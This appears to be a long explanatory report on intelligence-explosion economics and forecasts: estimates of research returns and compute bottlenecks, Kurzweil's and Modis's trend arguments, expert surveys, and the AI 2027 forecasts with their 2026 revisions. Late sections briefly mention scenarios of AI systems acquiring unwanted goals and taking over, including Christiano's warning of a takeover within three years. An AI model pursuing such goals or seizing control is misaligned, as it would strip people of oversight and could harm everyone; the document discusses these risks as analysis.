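| 20 | about 1 million | 5.6 | 10 | 32 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 6.5 | 15 | 99 |
| No limit | infinite | 7.5 | never | never |

With *r* at 1.2, the formula diverges after about 7.5 years. Growth accelerates slowly at first, and the doubling time has only halved when efficiency has risen a thousandfold.

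A value of *r* above 1 does not by itself mean that an explosion is near, because the date depends on the difference between λ and β. If λ were 0.06 and β 0.05, the formula would diverge after 72 years. If λ were 1 and β 0.83, it would diverge in less than five, although *r* is about 1.2 in both cases. Both periods are counted from the time when AI systems do all the research. Historical data can usually identify only the ratio of the exponents, because when research input and efficiency both grow exponentially, many pairs of exponents fit equally well. In US productivity data, the two series are so closely correlated that, Erdil and colleagues estimate, 66 years of observations are only as useful as about three for telling λ and β apart.

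Progress can still be fast when *r* is below 1. Suppose handing research to machines raises research input tenfold overnight. With λ at 0.6, progress immediately becomes about four times faster. Even with *r* at 0.8, efficiency would then rise a thousandfold in about two years instead of 8.3, though its growth would slow throughout. This would be the short burst that many of Thorstad's critics now defend.

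### Do ideas get harder to find?

Most of the evidence on β comes from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research effort was rising substantially across a range of industries, products and firms, while progress per researcher was falling sharply. The eighteenfold figure for Moore's law that Thorstad used against Bostrom also comes from this paper.

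Such figures are compatible with a high *r*, even though they seem to count against an intelligence explosion. Research input doubled about four times while chips went through their 21 doublings, which gives an *r* of about 5. This did not lead to an explosion because people were still doing the research.

For the US economy, *r* is much lower. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity grew by 1.41 percent a year and research input by 5.15 percent, which gives an *r* of 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' own central estimate corresponds to 0.32, and Erdil and colleagues got about 0.25 from a statistical model that allows for random fluctuations. If AI software behaved like the whole economy, automating the research would not start a software-only explosion.

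These three figures agree partly because they come from the same data, which are weak. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on US productivity, and they conclude that anyone who thinks it had an effect must have other reasons for thinking so. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* credits Aghion and colleagues with identifying another difficulty, which is that entrepreneurs may switch to a new product once the old one becomes hard to improve. Ideas could then get harder to find for every product without getting harder to find overall.

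### Estimates for AI software

Software needs its own estimates of *r*, but frequent records of its progress are rare, as Epoch AI notes in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*. Chess is an exception. Erdil and colleagues used the ratings of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, from 2013 to 2024. They counted a gain of about 99 rating points as a doubling of efficiency, because doubling the program's computing power raises its rating by about the same amount. They estimated *r* at 0.83.

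Other researchers have looked at AI more directly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of published papers in a field as a stand-in for research input. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, modeled an explosion on fixed compute and needed a value of *r* for it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson had argued earlier that year that automating AI research could start such an explosion. The newest estimate is in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which also compares the others:

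| Source | Field | Central *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | several | none given | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

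Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. The six estimates are also not fully independent, because a handful of people produced them from overlapping data.

The estimate of *r* depends heavily on how research input is measured. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use residual connections, an idea inspired by work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language leaves out part of the research effort. They think a broader count would probably grow more slowly and so give a higher *r*. But when they used the growth of staff and computing budgets at OpenAI since late 2022 instead, they got an *r* of about 0.96. That is half the value they got by counting papers on language models, and it is below the threshold instead of above it.

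Even a precise estimate would come from conditions unlike those of an intelligence explosion. Jones devised the equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, but in an explosion they would grow by orders of magnitude. The equation also treats better AI as more AI, though nobody knows how many ordinary researchers it would take to equal one very clever one. Ho and Whitfill doubt that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would be of much use.

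### Two models from late 2026

The standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. To try to correct this, Tadepalli, of the research organization GovAI, separates efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on tasks that AI can already do, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do. An intelligence explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the same chips are spread across more tasks without adding research labor.

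Efficiency and capability each have their own returns figure, and both figures must exceed 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the logarithm of annual growth in algorithmic efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of annual growth in laboratory staff (about 2.4-fold) and gets 1.07. The capability calculation starts from the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system has a 50 percent chance of completing. This horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given how task lengths are distributed in one set of software and research tests, each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that humans still do. Tadepalli credits a little under half of the trend to software and the rest to added compute. The resulting capability figure is 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

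Tadepalli then drew all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the ranges only reflect how much published estimates vary. The estimates vary most for efficiency growth, from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year. Knowing the true rate would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome.

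The 1.07 figure is probably too high. Laboratories bought far more compute while they were hiring, and some of the efficiency gains must have come from the additional experiments this allowed. Dividing by staff growth alone attributes all of the gains to people. With Ho and Whitfill's combined growth rate for staff and compute, the same calculation gives about 0.8.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) come closer to a test that a company could run on its own data. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which summarizes an AI model's ability in one number. On past trends, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. They estimate that efficiency and research input have both roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. For progress to sustain itself, a 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research effort, which means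 raising research productivity by about 15 percent per point. They roughly estimate the actual increase at 9 percent per point, by spreading a fourfold speed-up that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points gained since early 2025.

They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough but is getting stronger. They consider the fourfold figure too high, which would put the true gain even further below the threshold. But 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and the latest points may have brought larger gains than the early ones. The threshold is also uncertain. One of the efficiency estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold growth a year for the whole process of building a model. If that is right and research input still triples, *r* is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent, below their estimate of the actual gain.

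### The compute bottleneck

AI research needs both ideas and chips to run experiments. If experiments are the scarce input, a million extra machine researchers may spend most of their time waiting for results. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, more researchers can always make up for a lack of compute, for example by designing better experiments or choosing them more carefully.

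With σ = 0.5 and equal weights on researchers (*L*) and compute (*K*), research output is 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*). Suppose that both start at 1 and only the number of researchers grows:

| Researchers multiplied by | Output if σ = 0.5 | Output if σ = 1 | Output if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 million | 2.00 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | no limit | no limit |

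At σ = 0.5 and with compute fixed, adding researchers can at most double research output. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, progress slows once output stops rising, no matter how high *r* looked at the start.

The ceiling rises steeply as σ approaches 1. Tom Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a σ of about 0.83, at which unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress by a factor of about 30. At that limit, a year of today's progress would take about 12 days.

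Even σ = 1, which has no ceiling, weakens the feedback. Ho and Whitfill estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of AI research spending. If spending shares reflect how much each input contributes, growth in labor alone achieves only a third of what growth in both would, so *r* must be cut to a third of its original value. Both of their central estimates in the table above then fall below 1.

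### Two opposite answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from companies' behavior. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per researcher, the two inputs are probably good substitutes, whereas a nearly constant ratio means they are complements. Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of staff, wages, compute and chip prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

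Their basic version gives a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and researchers easy to substitute for each other. In a second version, they replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Each experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers would achieve nothing without extra experiments. In their model, a software-only explosion is plausible under the first estimate, but under the second it would require ideas to get *easier* to find, in which case human researchers could have set one off without AI.

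The data are not enough to determine which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong for that reason. Training compute also appears on both sides of that version's equation, so part of its close fit is automatic. The one-third ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10 percent.

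Some people reply to the bottleneck objection that compute per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if σ were very low, one of the two inputs should have become a hard constraint long ago. This is a reasonable argument against a low σ for raw compute, but it is much weaker for large experiments, because the cost of each one grew along with the budgets.

The dispute then depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Someone who can learn the same thing from a test a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many tests with the same compute. If AI researchers are better than humans at extrapolating from small experiments, compute becomes less of a bottleneck. In May 2025, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reported evidence against relying on such extrapolation, since the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take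 the most compute to find and validate.

Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues suggests the same. They retrained older model designs with and without particular innovations, and accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, and only about 2.6 from the rest. If future improvements are similar, software cannot get far ahead of hardware. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers found methods suited to large scale because growing budgets gave them a reason to look for them. Researchers with fixed compute would look for other methods. Past data cannot show what they would find, so Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover.

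### How long an acceleration could last

Software efficiency must have a maximum, since no program can do useful work with zero computation, but nobody knows how far away it is. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of about 700, or between nine and ten doublings of efficiency. If ten more doublings remain, they would take 3.7 years with λ at 0.6 and *r* at 1.2, and the last one would still take about three months. With the same λ but *r* at 3, they would take less than two years, and the last one about two weeks. Growth speeds up slowly when *r* is only a little above 1. With *r* at 1.2, the doubling time would fall from six months to one only after 26 doublings, a gain of more than 60-million-fold.

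Some parts of the software are closer to their limits than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level routines that run calculations on a chip. If these already use half of a chip's capacity, they can improve at most twofold. AI systems may also help with some parts and not others, and the rest then become bottlenecks of the kind Thorstad described. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part that machines can't yet improve. They also think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than across the economy.

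Experiments also take time, no matter how many researchers there are. The standard equation has no term for this, so it implies that a sudden, large increase in researchers would produce nearly instant progress. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many copies of the AI researcher Alec Radford could not make infinite progress in five minutes. Ord makes the same point in terms of generation times. Data may be another limit. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software-only explosion less likely if most past gains came from better training data rather than better algorithms.

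Companies are pushing back several of these limits by buying more compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year and that the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. Money and electricity supply limit how long this can continue. An annual budget of $500 billion that tripled every year would reach about $120 trillion after five years, roughly the world's annual economic output. Cheaper chips would let companies buy more compute with the same money, but spending growth would still have to slow within a few years unless AI made the economy itself grow much faster.

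Some economists think that automating AI research could produce a singularity. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model an economy in which higher output pays for more research and advances in one field help others. In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5 percent of the work in other sectors produces a singularity within six years, counted from a starting point that no company has reached. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent the singularity if automation spreads fast enough. In a review of the economics of advanced AI, Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to produce everything, including more machines, would raise growth dramatically, whereas automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone.

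## Trend curves, dated predictions and expert surveys

Growth models describe what follows once machines do AI research, but not when that will start. The best-known dates are Ray Kurzweil's, which he got by extending trend curves: 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity.

### Kurzweil's law and his two dates

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that technology, like biological evolution, builds on its own results. Engineers use each generation of tools to make the next, so capability grows exponentially. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people also invest more in it, and the growth rate itself rises. Any single method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually runs out. Kurzweil predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019, but he expected a new method to take over each time.

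His main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. For each machine he plotted instructions per second per $1,000, adjusted for inflation, on a scale where exponential growth appears as a straight line. The points curved upward because the doubling time was shrinking. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. The integrated circuit was the fifth technology on the chart, so the trend had continued through four changes of technology.

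Kurzweil calls this "double" exponential growth. One example is 2^(2^*t*), which runs 2, 4, 16, 256, 65,536. Its doubling time keeps shrinking, as in hyperbolic growth, but the function has a finite value at every date. Kurzweil accepts that his curve contains no mathematical break. He uses "the Singularity" to mean the period when growth looks vertical to people with today's brains.

He applied the same reasoning to progress in general. He thought its pace was doubling every decade, so the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 pace. The total is 20,460 years if the ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the 2001 pace, but under 15,000 if the pace rises smoothly. Both totals assume that progress can be measured, but there is no agreed unit for it.

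In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil based the two dates, 2029 and 2045, on estimates of computing power. He put the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and expected $1,000 to buy that much by about 2020. He allowed more time for software, expecting scientists to scan the brain in ever finer detail and have a working model of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. By 2029, he predicted, computers would pass the Turing test by convincing human judges in typed conversation that they were people. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his stronger claim that an AI will by then "do everything that any human being can do". For 2045 he expected $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second, as much as ten billion brains. If the world spent $1 trillion on computing that year, the new machines would have a billion times the capacity of all human brains today.

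Kurzweil's date of 2045 depends on his choice of a billionfold as the threshold. A millionfold would have given a date around 2037. The date also depends on hardware continuing to accelerate, because getting from 10^16 to 10^26 in 25 years takes 33 doublings, or one every nine months. Researchers at Epoch AI found in 2022 that the performance per dollar of graphics processors had doubled only about every two and a half years since 2006. At that rate, 33 doublings would take about 83 years instead of 25.

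Kurzweil reaffirmed both dates in 2024, in *The Singularity Is Nearer*. AI had advanced quickly by then, but mostly not in the way he had described. Companies bought enormous numbers of chips instead of waiting for them to get cheap, and they trained models on text instead of copying the brain. Collins also disputes the brain-copying step, because he thinks intelligence comes from society. If human-level AI arrives by 2029, Kurzweil will still have been right about the date.

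### S-curves and missing milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist and professional forecaster, thinks Kurzweil mistook the lower half of an S-curve for an exponential. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) describes growth whose speed depends on both how much has already happened and how much room remains, as with rabbits in a fenced field. The curve starts out almost exactly exponential, bends in the middle and flattens at a ceiling. When the quantity reaches 13 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15 percent too high, and Modis considers this the point where nobody could still confuse the two. By then, only a seven- or eightfold increase remains. In his examples, which include American oil production and world population, the "knee" where growth seems to take off comes at 7 to 13 percent of the ceiling, which leaves at most a fourteenfold increase.

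Kurzweil replies that when one S-curve flattens, another begins. Modis answers that successive S-curves together form a larger S-curve, which flattens too. Both points can be true, because the disagreement is about how high the larger curve goes, which early data don't reveal. For example, an S-curve that Modis fits to world population in the twentieth century levels off at around ten billion people, but one that he fits to the data since the time of Christ levels off at 1.75 trillion, in about the year 2700.

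Modis's record suggests that S-curves can mislead forecasters as badly as exponentials. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a chip to grow less than eightfold before growth stopped. Intel's largest processors then had about three billion, and Thorstad gives a figure of 114 billion for the best chip of 2022. In 2005 Modis forecast that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would stall at 33 percent of the population. About three-quarters of the world's population is online today.

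Modis also argues from a list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe, which Kurzweil drew on for one of his own charts. Modis uses the list in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (2024). If milestones were arriving at an exponentially rising rate, three more should have followed in 2008, 2015 and 2018. None did, according to Modis in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*. His S-curve puts the next one around 2033, and he suggests it may be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering.

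The missing milestones are a problem for Kurzweil, but what counts as a milestone is a matter of judgment, and it is hard to judge at the time. A historian in 2060 might well count the arrival of large language models as one. The number of milestones also has little bearing on Good's mechanism, which could start as easily after a period of slow progress as after a rapid one.

### A chart that always ends at the present

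Kurzweil's most disputed chart is called "Countdown to Singularity". For each major event since the origin of life, he plotted how long ago it happened against the time until the next one, on two logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily, especially the early evolutionary ones.

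Kurzweil answers this kind of complaint with a plot of key events from 15 separate sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the events form much the same line. This is a fair reply to the charge that he chose events to suit himself, but it doesn't remove a bias that all 15 sources share. Anyone who writes a history of everything gives more space to recent times. A list with one event from a billion years ago, one from 100 million years ago, one from ten million and so on down to last decade makes a straight line on this chart, whether or not anything sped up.

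Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of *Wired* magazine, raised a different problem in a 2006 essay, which he has since reposted on The Technium as *The Singularity Is Always Near*. Kurzweil's line stopped about 30 years before the present, and when the journalist Kevin Drum extended it, it appeared to show the Singularity happening right then. Kelly argues that every point on an exponential curve looks like the takeoff if the graph ends there, so Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the chart in 1800 and concluded that the Singularity was already happening.

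That is correct for exponential growth, but a hyperbolic curve goes to infinity at a date that doesn't depend on where the graph ends. Kurzweil's chart still can't be used to find that date, because its horizontal axis counts years back from the present, which amounts to assuming that the date is the present. Counting back from 2045 would change the plotted age of a million-year-old event by only 0.004 percent. Only events from the last few centuries could show which of the two dates fits better, and the choice of events matters most in that period.

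Kelly also doubts that people inside such a transition could recognize it. He imagines a caveman trying to convince his friends that they have all started talking. If he is right, neither the executives who announced the Singularity in 2026 nor the people who contradicted them could have known who was correct.

In 2007 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, compared Kurzweil's ideas to good food blended with dog excrement, so that nobody could separate the good from the bad. In 2023 he told an interviewer that language models had shaken his deepest beliefs and that AI might soon eclipse humanity. He changed his mind because of what the new systems could do, and did not take back his objections to Kurzweil's charts.

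### Predictions whose dates have come

Long before today's systems existed, several people predicted when machine intelligence would arrive, and the roboticist Hans Moravec did so twice. In 2025, Anthropic told the US government to expect "powerful AI", roughly a system smarter than Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Position in December 2026 |
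|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not in the twentieth century | Wrong |
| Moravec, 1988 | Computing power for human-level AI before 2010 | Right about the power by his own estimate, but human-level AI did not follow |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 | Open, with four years left |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI by 2040, far beyond it by 2050 | Open |
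| Kurzweil, 2005 | A brain's worth of computing for $1,000 by about 2020 | Wrong by a factor of a few hundred |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI by 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Singularity in 2045 | Open |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Due within months |

Moravec's first prediction is the most instructive. He estimated that the brain performs about 10^13 calculations per second, and supercomputers passed that speed in the early 2000s. But nobody knew how to program them to think, so predicting when hardware would be fast enough did not predict when AI would arrive. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's prediction precise enough to test and concludes that it will probably fail.

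The early forecasters were mostly too optimistic, but a few famous names are a poor sample. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions in 2012 and found that over a third placed AI 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, regardless of the decade. Experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. These findings are a reason to distrust dates based only on intuition, but they don't show that AI will always be 15 to 25 years away, because the same pattern would appear if the forecasts were wrong every time until the last.

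### What AI researchers have answered

Polling many researchers avoids relying on a few famous optimists. In 2012 and 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups: people from two sets of conferences, members of a Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited authors in the field. They asked for the year by which there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Of the 549 people they approached, 170 answered, and the median answer was 2040. Respondents gave superintelligence a 75 percent chance of following within 30 years and a 10 percent chance of following within two.

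Response rates ranged from 10 percent in the Greek association to 65 percent among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence. The conference group's median was 2040, while the other three groups' medians ranged from 2048 to 2050. The people most interested in the subject therefore made the overall result earlier.

Since 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues at the research group AI Impacts have run larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading machine learning conferences. They ask a harder question, which is when unaided machines will do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, asked a panel about the methods behind current systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of computer scientists, economists, policy experts and people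 in the industry to weigh scenarios for 2030.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 | 50% chance of machines doing most professions | 2040 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | 50% chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply | about 2061 |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 738 | same | about 2060 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 2,778 | same | 2047 |
| AAAI, 2025 | 475 | Will scaling up current approaches produce AGI? | 76% said unlikely or very unlikely |
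| Forecasting Research Institute, 2025 | panel of 339 | Chance of rapid or slow AI progress by 2030 | 23% rapid, 28% slow |

Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, the median forecast for when machines would be able to do every task moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. The wording of the question made a bigger difference. In 2023 some participants were asked about every *occupation* instead, and their median was 2116, 69 years later. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates can't both be right. People seem to picture something different when they read the word "occupation", and nobody knows which answer to believe.

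Only one of these questions dealt directly with an intelligence explosion. The 2016 survey described an argument that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. When asked how likely this argument was to be broadly correct, 12 percent of respondents said quite likely, 17 percent likely, 21 percent about even, 24 percent unlikely and 26 percent quite unlikely. The answers had changed only slightly by 2023. The question did not include a date, so someone could answer "quite likely" and still expect no intelligence explosion this century.

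The older surveys are now mainly of historical interest because events have overtaken many of their answers. The 2016 respondents expected machines to start proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals around 2060, but OpenAI published 722 machine-written papers in October 2026, more than thirty years earlier. Even the two 2025 panels answered before this year's results. Researchers who build AI systems have no special training in predicting them, and only 21 percent of those AI Impacts approached in 2016 replied.

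### How AI 2027 produces its dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the most influential recent forecast, is a month-by-month story of how a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. It has two alternative endings, human extinction and a slowdown. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and his co-author Eli Lifland is an experienced forecaster. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland and his interviewer explain that numerical forecasts underlie the story and that any single detail of it was unlikely. Lifland recalls giving a 10 or 20 percent chance to one major plot point, the kind of goal the AI systems end up with.

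The team made its forecast in stages. It first estimated when AI would match the best human programmers, partly by extending the trend in time horizons. It then estimated how much faster such a system would make AI research, how soon that would produce the next, better system, and so on up to superintelligence. This gave a range of possible dates. In a note added in November 2025, the team explained that 2027 was the single most likely year and that the medians were somewhat later.

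Its successor, the AI Futures Model, begins with an "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It then simulates how automation speeds up research. Thomas Kwa's rival model at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, is meant to be easier to understand. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Kwa's model has 8 parameters and the AI Futures Model has 33, and changing just one of those 33 can move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter governs whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially.

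Partly for this reason, the team switched in August to relying mainly on how much AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) includes a version simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose AI makes programmers twice as fast today, so the gain over unaided work is 1. Suppose this gain doubles every five months and an automated coder corresponds to programmers working 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028. Other starting values that appear in the same update give other dates:

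| Speed of programmers today | Gain doubles every | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic staff survey) | 3.5 months | May 2027 |
| 2 times (Kokotajlo's median) | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 2 times | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 times (top of the range in a METR study) | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04 times (bottom of that range) | 5 months | spring 2030 |

METR thinks its study understated the gain from AI, because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Staff surveys probably overstate the gain. Most of the disagreement about the date therefore comes from disagreement about how much AI helps programmers now.

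Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating coding speed, company revenue and time horizons gave him nearly the same answer. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it sounds because he guessed the inputs to all three, and the team admits that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views.

### From 2027 to 2029 and back

The dates have moved a good deal in both directions:

| Date of forecast | What the forecasters expected |
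|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians somewhat later |
| Around New Year 2026 | Automated coder in late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | Even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (the whole team) |

When the dates slipped in late 2025, Marcus took it as proof that the scenario had never had a sound basis. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he added that AGI would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, said many others had also pushed their dates back over the previous year as they saw how uneven AI's abilities were, according to *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Antena 3's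 Romanian account of a report in *The Guardian*.

The team also checked its scenario against events. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, a figure they raised to 75 percent in July. A writer at Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mostly from benchmark scores and data center construction, and that the score was only 17 percent for how much AI speeds up AI research, the measure closest to the feedback loop. A member of the team replied that company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't show that AI is speeding up AI research as much as predicted.

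The April revision brought Lifland's date forward by about as much as Kokotajlo's (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The largest revision followed a METR report on Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from this that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. In August, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of an effect that large by November.

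They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their methods for dating the superhuman researcher give these results:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only the runs that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |
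| Extending the recent trend in AI's judgment about experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the rise in speed-up per point of the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extending the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

These methods overlap heavily, and most depend on data from one company. If the true acceleration at Anthropic were at the bottom of METR's range, AI's share would be about 1.2 times, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for last May, and most of the surprise would disappear. Lifland and colleagues have also not worked out why their August model was so far off. Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, but Lifland's moved by about three years in under three months, which implies that either the earlier range was too narrow or the new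 one is.

All these dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development. The team had been unclear about this condition until it explicitly adopted it in August. The forecasts are therefore about what is technically possible, and the team is publicly urging companies and governments to pause development.

### Reactions in late 2026

Other people moved their predicted dates earlier in the same weeks. Clark now thinks that full recursive self-improvement is more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). He cites new mathematical results and a P-Zero Research test of AI's judgment about experiments. P-Zero's work had also influenced the AI Futures team. Forecasters who read the same few reports tend to revise their dates together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters.

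Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI from human feedback, gave the starkest warning. In November he told an audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz recounts a podcast in which Christiano described very rapid progress as close, with a potential takeover within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until safety and security are much better. A takeover would not require endless acceleration, so Christiano could be right about the danger even if Thorstad is right about diminishing returns.

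Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks that some people are overreacting, and that much of the November shift was a late response to things the companies had been saying for months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disagrees with the whole approach. He argues that records of how OpenAI and Google staff actually use AI show it coping with much shorter tasks than benchmarks suggest, and that the gap between these records and the forecasts is growing. His evidence concerns current ability, where forecasts are easiest to check. If he is right, the extrapolations start from an overestimate of what AI can do now.

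### Who gains from an early or a late date

Marcus calls scenarios like AI 2027 "practically marketing materials" for companies that need to raise money. Executives do have that incentive, but the AI Futures team has a different one. People who want a pause get more attention if the danger is one year away than if it is twenty, and the November update argues for a pause in the same post as the forecast.

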